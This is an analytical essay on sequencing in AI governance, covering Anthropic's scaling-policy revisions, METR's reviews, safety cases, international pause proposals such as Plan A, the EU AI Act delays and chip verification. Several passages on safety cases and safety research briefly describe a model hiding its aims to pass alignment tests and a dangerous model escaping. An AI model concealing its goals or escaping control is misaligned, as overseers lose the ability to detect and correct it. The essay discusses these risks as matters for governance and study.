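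According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A footnote allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

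The rules for testing changed too, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). At first the company fixed its tests in advance and ran them every three months, but it found that this left staff too busy running tests to improve them. From October 2024 it had to argue, using the best tests available at the time, that each model was far enough below the thresholds, and it allowed up to six months between full assessments.

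In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. They include stronger protection for the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. In the same month the company narrowed its security standard so that the protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came much more from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards than from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may be correct, but the change also shows how easily a company that writes its own precondition can adjust it just when it has to be met.

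Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards, but the most demanding measures are now recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. In place of the old promise, it publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

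Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026. It promises delay in two situations, both involving a model that has passed the policy's threshold for automating research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
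- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is level with Anthropic, which is when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

Both promises also depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about how others will behave. He is discussing promises to pause if competitors do, but his point also applies here, because Anthropic will rarely have "clear evidence" about what another company is training in private.

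### What the policy achieved, and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic (2026) claimed several successes when it announced version 3.0. Its staff had built better classifiers because they had to meet the ASL-3 standard, and meeting it had proved manageable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such policies by March 2026, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

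Critics say that Anthropic broke its word. The company had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many people took that as binding. Williams and Freund point out that the exceptions always made the promise conditional, but say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was firm. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not follow.

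The critics have the stronger argument on one point. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using the exception it had included, while acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers overtook it, "has not yet arisen". Because Anthropic removed the promise before that situation arose, nobody found out whether it would have stopped. The policy is therefore good evidence that an if-then commitment can get a company to build safeguards when they are practical, but little evidence about whether such a commitment can make a company wait when they aren't.

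### Which of Anthropic's reasons count against the order itself

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: an anti-regulatory political climate, safeguards that no single company could build, and thresholds that turned out to be ambiguous.

The political climate has no bearing on whether safeguards should come before dangerous models. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models passed its thresholds, but found that they cared more about competitiveness and growth, which left it the only company bound by its rule. The climate may be changing. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one professor who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation and another who thinks Republicans may cooperate. Objections that an election can remove are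 therefore about the timing of a law or about acting alone.

The difficulty of the safeguards is also mostly a reason against one company acting alone. Anthropic's example is the highest security standard defined by RAND, a research organisation. The standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers when they make a target their top priority. RAND calls it "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies. A law that required this standard would stop every developer until governments helped them meet it. Supporters of strict order might welcome that, although they would have to count the longer wait as a drawback. A company that adopted the same requirement alone would have to stop indefinitely while its competitors continued.

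Anthropic found that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. A government or an international agency would have just as much trouble telling, so ambiguous thresholds are a problem for the sequence itself.

Williams and Freund describe a related problem, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one meant costly safeguards or even a pause. Ambiguity makes that incentive more dangerous, since a company can choose the convenient reading without lying. An outside judge would reduce the problem but would still have to interpret the same evidence.

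### Biology and the trial with 153 novices

Anthropic calls the uncertain region near a threshold a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge that it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model that has the knowledge may still lack practical skill.

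The obvious remedy is to test how people perform with a model's help. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

This offers some reassurance about those models and is better evidence than any written test. The reassurance is limited, though, because a trial of this size can easily miss a large effect if few people succeed. Suppose 10% of novices would complete a set of tasks alone and 20% would with a model's help. With about 76 people in each group, researchers would expect roughly 8 successes in one and 15 in the other. They would get a statistically significant result less than half the time, even though doubling the success rate would matter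 a great deal for a danger as serious as a biological weapon.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results appeared the following February. Anthropic, which has also supported a long laboratory trial, says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer would therefore have to slow down a great deal to wait for each result before its next release. Otherwise, the results would cover only models it has already replaced.

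Researchers can still get some use from an old trial's results by giving the older models and the new one the same quick tests. If the scores are similar, the trial's findings probably still hold, but not if the new model does much better. Results would also stay relevant for longer if models improved more slowly, so people who care about good evidence have a reason to support pacing even before they know what the evidence will show.

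Developers can also deal with ambiguity by treating an unclear result as a dangerous one. Anthropic did this when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its models needed them. That was possible because the safeguards were a manageable burden. If the safeguard were a two-year halt, this approach would be much harder to follow, and decision-makers would want evidence that the tests can't provide.

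### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. In March 2025 the lower of its two thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The version in force since July is met if either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

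Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods get three times as much out of it, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The developer still has to estimate what progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

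METR reviewed Anthropic's August assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it.

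METR had unusually good access but still found much of the evidence open to several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Outside readers saw less of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

Five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Relying on forecasts is sensible because benchmark scores show faster research only once the research is done and, as Zinner notes, Anthropic had just admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has not published the ones it relied on.

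Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. It plans to do ambitious security research, examine its models' alignment more systematically, and publish a risk report with outside review. It also plans to keep complete records of its AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour. Before version 3.0, it would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

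The company delayed the training of its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Lifland estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because the company's research continued in the meantime.

### Arguing that a model is safe

If nobody can specify the right tests and safeguards in advance, a rule can instead require the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Anthropic moved toward this approach because it found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

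Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. It makes eight main claims about the danger of misaligned models. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Four further claims support this, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models badly, how the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. If such misalignment exists anyway, other precautions are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe, according to the report.

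An auditor could accept both of those last judgements and still not know how large the risk is. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is at most 5% × 45%, or about 2.3%, which is more than seven times as high. The supporting claims may also fail together, because a model that was good at hiding its aims could pass the alignment tests and could also have gone unnoticed among the earlier models that seemed reassuring.

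### Westover's objections

Some people would make such arguments the main control on the pace of AI, an approach Alek Westover calls safety-case-based pacing. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors weren't convinced, the company would halt development until it had answered them. Westover (2026) objects to this approach on several grounds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

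He thinks it triggers a halt too late. He asks readers to imagine a magic box that shows, without error, whether deploying a model in a given way would cause direct harm. Even then, he would not want the box to be the only control. Thieves could steal a company's methods and use them without its safeguards, even if the company itself had deployed nothing dangerous. A driver who knows exactly where a cliff is should still slow down well before it, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. He shares Carlsmith's doubt that rivals would believe a promise to stop later, and adds that a surprise halt leaves governments little time to reach an agreement.

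Part of this objection applies only to rules about deployment. A rule can also require a safety case before training begins, and require that case to show that weights and methods are secure. It can also set the limit some distance below the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The company gave up the fixed figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to establish how large a buffer should be. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, it lasts about five. So the faster AI advances, the earlier a developer has to start slowing down, and Westover is right that a rule tuned to last year's speed could stop a developer too late.

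His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, and the pressure to continue would bias them towards approval. He expects companies to carry on much as before, but with the auditors' endorsement. A vague standard would also let regulators favour one company over another.

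Anthropic's planned IPO is a small example of the pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which nobody yet knows.

Westover also warns that safety cases could hold AI back for too long, delaying its benefits or letting an adversary get ahead. This is consistent with his fear that auditors will approve too much, because an auditor who can't tell a good case from a bad one may approve a dangerous model from a favoured company and reject a safe one from its rival.

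### Amodei's five principles

By June 2026 Amodei was already asking for the law to do what his company could not do alone. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory testing for several dangers, including loss of control and automated research. This partly answers a complaint that Williams and Freund had made in the spring, that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei set out five principles for such a law in November:

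| Principle | What it would require | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | How dangerous the model is, judged by its developer |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed organisations test models, and the government can block releases, internal use and training | How dangerous the model is, judged by outsiders |
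| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have | Whether the company's precautions are adequate and work as described |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors | Whether the model is much more capable than the last |
| Pacing the frontier | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | How fast capabilities, and perhaps safeguards, are improving |

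The testing principle resembles the system Westover criticises, but it avoids several of his objections. It covers training and internal use as well as release. A government would make the final decision, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrariness and secrecy. Amodei also wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. Official approval is less valuable to a company if it offers no protection in court.

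None of this supplies the missing science. Lifland, who works with Westover, thinks contested judgements about blocking models are unavoidable for now. He still wants the government to have the power to block them, because otherwise the public must trust each company to weigh public safety against its own profits. So Lifland and Westover disagree with Amodei mainly about how much to rely on blocking. Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland and Westover would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector can measure without deciding whether a model is dangerous.

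### Whether a flawed gate is still worth having

A safety check that sometimes passes a dangerous model can still make models safer, because developers have to prepare for it. They have a reason to do safety work as long as that work improves their chances of passing. For example, Anthropic built better classifiers to meet its own standard long before anyone could be certain that its models needed them.

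That argument is weaker if auditors can't distinguish real safety work from a well-written document, because companies will then put their effort into the document. A gate is most likely to produce useful work when somebody can check the result directly, for example by hiring people to try to get past the classifiers, and least likely to for hidden misalignment, where it is unclear whether the checks work.

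A public deadline may also produce such work without any gate. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do the same. The goal was not binding, and nothing would have stopped if the company had missed it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. But the company had chosen a goal it thought it could probably reach. A gate is needed most for work that is expensive or may fail, because a company can miss a voluntary goal for such work and carry on.

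### Whether slowing down has to wait for better measurement

Some people would respond to this uncertainty with another sequencing claim, that a mature science of risk assessment must come before anyone slows AI down. Westover rejects this claim because he thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the poor security of AI companies are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

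Deciding whether to slow down usually takes much less precision than certifying that a model is safe. Take the earlier worked example, in which a catastrophe does 100 units of harm and each year of benefits is worth 1. Suppose a slowdown means losing half a year of benefits but reduces the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. It is worthwhile if that risk is above 5%, so nobody needs to know whether the risk is 8% or 30%. An auditor deciding whether a model's risk is below one in 10,000 needs far better evidence.

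Someone who shares Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01%, which is below the 5% line, will see no reason to slow down. But that estimate also rests on an immature science, so immaturity by itself doesn't favour either side. Waiting for better measurement means development continues at its present speed.

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating risk from restraining capability. People can restrain capability with crude rules, such as a six-month delay before a new model is allowed to help with AI research, while the science of evaluation is still developing. Westover wants researchers to develop that science during the slowdown. They will need it to decide when to speed up again, because the evidence that justifies slowing down doesn't show when the slowdown can safely end.

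## Governance before scaling, and evidence before governance

A slowdown that doesn't rely on goodwill needs someone with the power to impose it. Many people who want one therefore believe that binding rules or an international agreement must exist before anyone builds superintelligence.

Governments often regulate a technology only after it arrives, as they did with cars. Scher and colleagues argue that this would be much harder with superintelligence. Until a dangerous model exists, inspectors need to watch only the computing clusters large enough to train one. Once it exists, they also have to watch computers that could run it. Its owners might also be too powerful to regulate. Under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, and it could give them unrivalled economic or military power if it did what they wanted.

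This argument doesn't settle how much governance is enough. Two detailed proposals give very different answers.

### A halt below today's frontier

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s would take roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

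The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would soon make a limit on computing power alone ineffective. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations could in four years match what a run of 10²⁴ achieves today, and those 16 chips could finish it in one to three weeks. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

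A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions or take stronger measures to stop it.

The conditions for lifting the halt are still undecided. They might include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored development project. So the proposal claims both that the agreement has to come before superintelligence and that alignment has to come before the agreement is relaxed.

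### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different agreement, called Plan A, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design or make them, so inspectors can ensure that they go only to licensed customers.
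2. The two governments trace the existing chips, mostly by finding large data centres and checking sales records. The planners expect them to find 98.5%.
3. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. Both countries limit how capable AI systems may be, and raise the limit together.
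5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. They confine these systems to guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment.
6. They allow superintelligence only when they have a plan for aligning it.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says he wants companies to publish how they train their models so that other companies and countries can catch up. If the deal collapses, he also wants the two sides to destroy any data centres built since it was made. Otherwise a new race would begin with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster than the one the deal had stopped. If nobody solves alignment, the pause could continue indefinitely.

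The two proposals differ most on whether AI should help solve alignment. Plan A depends on that help. Scher and colleagues call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, since any system able to do the work may be too dangerous to build. Under their proposed agreement, people would have to do the work with models no larger than those they already have.

They also disagree about how long an agreement can last. Alexander expects a deal that does nothing for fifty years to collapse, as several arms control agreements have. He adds that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Scher and colleagues want to be able to wait for decades, and they restrict research partly to make this possible. If agreements tend to break down within 20 years and expert-level systems can do the work, Plan A is the better design. Kokotajlo himself puts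 the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it.

### The case against early rules

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement, people would go without useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, secrets could leak to inspectors, and industry would face costs. If superintelligence is further away or less dangerous than they think, the agreement would bring little benefit in return.

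Early rules may also target the wrong thing, which is one side of Collingridge's dilemma. The draft agreement measures danger by the computation used in training, but developers have since found that a model can do better by using more computation for each answer. A technical body could revise the definitions, subject to a veto by the US and China, but it would have to notice the change in time.

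Another worry is that rules protect the companies already ahead. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 10% to the cost of a $250 million run. A halt could protect the leaders even more, since they could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to train a rival. Plan A avoids much of this by letting others catch up.

Bloggers disagree about how much safety rules would burden AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of proposed American rules at about 1%, with perhaps another 1% for the next round. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that direct costs understate the burden, because outside evaluators slow down everyone else in the company. This is a fair objection to rules meant only to test models, but a weaker one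 to a rule meant to slow development.

The most serious objection is that governments could abuse the powers an agreement would give them. Officials would know where every large cluster was, what it was doing, and what the leading researchers were working on. Scher and colleagues reply that a private company with superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. That reply depends on superintelligence arriving fairly soon. If it were still 50 years away, the surveillance would be the more immediate danger, and the agreement would need strong limits on what officials could do with the information.

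A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that companies would stay private. If a government believed that superintelligence was coming and was extremely dangerous, it might take the companies over. Plan A would then have to prevent abuse by the government that was supposed to enforce it.

### Domestic rules or an international agreement first

In Plan A, the deal with China comes before serious domestic regulation. A month after publishing it, some of its authors suggested that the reverse might be better. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the US government could slow its own companies almost immediately. They offer four options, from the simplest to the most difficult:

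- Pause all improvement of frontier models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish. That would leave 5% for everything else.
- Let companies use a model for AI research only when it is at least nine months old.
- Limit the risk a company may create, as judged by outside assessors. Their example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which would add up to about 11% over a year.

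Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal American methods. *America First* similarly asks whether the United States, as the only country able to produce a frontier model, could set the pace of AI development alone. But Chinese companies could still copy existing American models, so a domestic slowdown would do more to stop them from passing the American level than to stop them from reaching it.

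Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Lifland thinks the safety work needs far longer than that, and he wants the pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei also puts coordination with China last in his plan.

The British government prefers the opposite order. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reported after a November meeting in Paris that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027.

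The American and British governments could both be right to start where they have the most influence. American law can slow most of the frontier companies, while British law can't. But Britain could require incident reports or protect whistleblowers without waiting for other countries, and would then have working rules to show them. Either way, some domestic law has to come first, because Plan A has no global regulator and each country would need the power to control its own companies before it could keep its side of the deal.

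### Evidence before regulation

People who oppose early rules often make their own sequencing claim, that governments should not regulate a danger until somebody has shown it is real. Gans's argument that some harms become visible only through use supports this view. A rule based on a guess may also do harm without preventing any.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended a more careful version in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They want policy to be guided by evidence and also to help produce it. For instance, governments could encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

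In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that if governments require too much evidence before they regulate, they will systematically neglect dangers that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study the risks of AI.

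Both papers support rules that reveal information before anyone has proof of harm, so they are closer than their titles suggest. A disclosure rule wastes little if the danger turns out to be small, so it takes little evidence to justify one, and much more to justify a halt to training. Demanding evidence first is therefore reasonable for burdensome rules, but it is a poor reason to oppose lighter rules that would supply the evidence.

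California tried something like putting evidence before governance. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. He asked for rules grounded in evidence, and a group of experts reported the following June. In September 2025, he signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The demand for evidence was therefore more than an excuse for inaction, but the law doesn't let the state keep a dangerous model off the market. New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, but later amendments removed it.

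### Standards before enforcement

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. The main requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, officially because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the law. The standards bodies were originally due to finish by April 2025.

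The EU AI Act never required companies to follow the technical standards, though they do need to know how accurate an "accurate" system must be. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply, but it can also show compliance in other ways. Because the standards make compliance cheaper and more predictable, waiting for them may justify delaying the rules, but the delay isn't unavoidable. More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year postponement. Over a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes because people would go without the protections in the meantime.

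The Commission first proposed that the duties would start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by the two later dates at the latest. The Parliament and the member states kept only the dates. This is an important improvement, because the speed of the standards bodies' work no longer affects when the duties start. Legislators could still postpone the dates again.

These delays have little direct effect on superintelligence, since separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

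### Verification before agreement

Countries that don't trust each other are unlikely to limit their AI development unless they can check that the other side is doing the same, so some people conclude that reliable verification must come before an agreement. In 1946, a similar disagreement over what should come first helped defeat plans for international control of atomic energy.

Rodriguez and Cox summarise the case that verification is affordable. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

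Scher and colleagues think countries could sign an agreement before the verification technology is finished. Inspectors could start by visiting the chips in person and use automatic monitoring later. Scher and colleagues also describe one possible path to an agreement, in which verification develops gradually. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and early research on verification, then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they would test ways of checking how chips are used while negotiating limits, which would take effect only afterward.

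Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that better verification doesn't settle who gives up what. Plan A offers China access to American methods and time to catch up, which Washington may refuse. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Even perfect inspections wouldn't make either deal more acceptable.

Friedman's objection counts against treating verification as the only obstacle, but not against working on it now. If a crisis suddenly made both governments want a deal, developing the verification equipment from scratch would take one or two years that they could have spent on the safety work.

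### Who controls the precondition

"Rules before superintelligence" and "evidence before rules" both have the form "X must come before Y", and anyone who accepts one should be ready to answer the questions they ask about the other. Two especially useful questions are who controls when X arrives and who gains if it never does.

| Claim | Who has most control over X | Who gains if X never arrives |
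|---|---|---|
| An agreement before superintelligence | The US and Chinese governments | People who want a permanent ban, and companies whose existing models face no new rivals |
| Evidence before regulation | AI companies, which hold most of the evidence about their models | The companies that regulation would bind |
| Standards before enforcement | Standards bodies, whose committees include many industry experts | Companies that would have to comply |
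| Verification before agreement | Governments that fund the equipment and admit inspectors | Any country that expects to win a race |
| International principles before a domestic bill | Other governments | Companies that the bill would cover |

A claim can be true even if its supporters gain from delay. But a condition is unreliable if the people who control X benefit from its absence. AI companies can withhold evidence, whether or not they have a good reason. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of what METR found most informative. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires consensus among the members of its governing council for fundamental changes. At first, either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in force alone.

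The claims can also combine into a deadlock if scaling requires rules, rules require evidence, and the evidence comes only from scaling. Taken literally, they would prevent both scaling and rulemaking. In practice development would continue, because companies don't need permission until a government acts. The demand for evidence before rules would therefore prevail, even if the argument for rules before scaling were just as good.

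One remedy is to decide in advance what happens if X is still missing on a given date, as the European legislators did. A law might require outside testing from 2028 unless regulators show by then that it is unnecessary. Critics of a halt could ask that it end on a set date unless governments renew it. Supporters would probably refuse, since one failed vote could restart the race.

### What exists in December 2026

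On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it leaves room for a later federal law. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

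The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, the opposite of the European order. That is sensible if the auditors help to improve the standards, but they have no deadline for finishing an audit.

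The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its signers declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). The companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. The United States and China did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026)).

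Measured against what the two international proposals require, the position is as follows:

| Part of the precondition | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Met for the largest American developers | California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027 |
| Outside checks on companies | Partly met | Auditors under the accord, and evaluators at some companies, all voluntary |
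| Communication between the US and China | Partly met | Steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents |
| Verification of how other countries use their chips | Absent | Proposals and early research |
| An agreed limit on training or capability | Absent | Nothing binding |
| Power to halt a company that exceeds the limit | Absent | Companies' own promises to be able to shut systems down |

The American government also examines frontier models before release, but outsiders can't tell how well. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the voluntary framework for these reviews. Anyone who wants evidence before regulation has a reason to support that request.

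The state laws are the only binding American rules in the table, and they may not last. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a proposal that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The proposal had not become law by July. If Congress adopted it without a federal disclosure rule, disclosure, the only part of the precondition now met, would become voluntary again.

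## Strict order compared with work in parallel

A government with the power to slow AI could stop scaling until the safety work is finished, or it could let both continue and change how much effort goes into each. Manufacturers face a similar choice whenever one job depends on another, and engineers have worked out when it helps to start the second job early.

### Overlapping two jobs

Suppose a manufacturer has to design a plastic part and then make a mould for it. The mould makers can wait for the final design or start from an early version. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, warned that careless overlapping can raise costs and lower quality. According to *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development*, two quantities in their framework determine how much overlap is worthwhile. Upstream information evolution is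 how the results of the first job change before they become final. Downstream sensitivity is how much rework the second job needs when those results change. Overlapping is worthwhile when the results settle early and changes to them require little rework.

Say the design takes 10 weeks and the mould takes 8. In strict order, the mould is ready after 18 weeks. If the mould makers start after 6 weeks, they finish after 14, plus however long it takes to correct the mould for later changes:

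time saved = 4 weeks − (number of late changes × weeks of rework per change)

If four late changes each took half a week to correct, overlapping would still save two weeks. Twelve would take six weeks to correct, so overlapping would finish later than strict order. But if each correction took a tenth of a week, overlapping would save nearly three weeks even with twelve changes.

If the mould is badly wrong when the design becomes final in week 10, the mould makers can scrap it, start again and still finish in week 18, when they would have finished if they had waited. At worst, overlapping wastes four weeks of work.

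Whether safety research should be finished before scaling begins depends on the kind of safety research. Developers can add a better classifier to a finished model without retraining it, so they lose little by scaling before the classifier is ready. But if researchers discover that a training method teaches models to hide their aims, correcting the mistake could mean repeating months of training. And a developer can scrap a dangerous model only if nobody has stolen it and it hasn't escaped, so the worst result of doing both jobs at once is far worse than wasted work.

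Some results also become reliable sooner than others. Companies already know a lot about limiting access to a model's weights, but the methods they use to detect deception may stop working on the next model. Overlap is least attractive for work like deception detection, where early results are unreliable and late corrections may be impossible.

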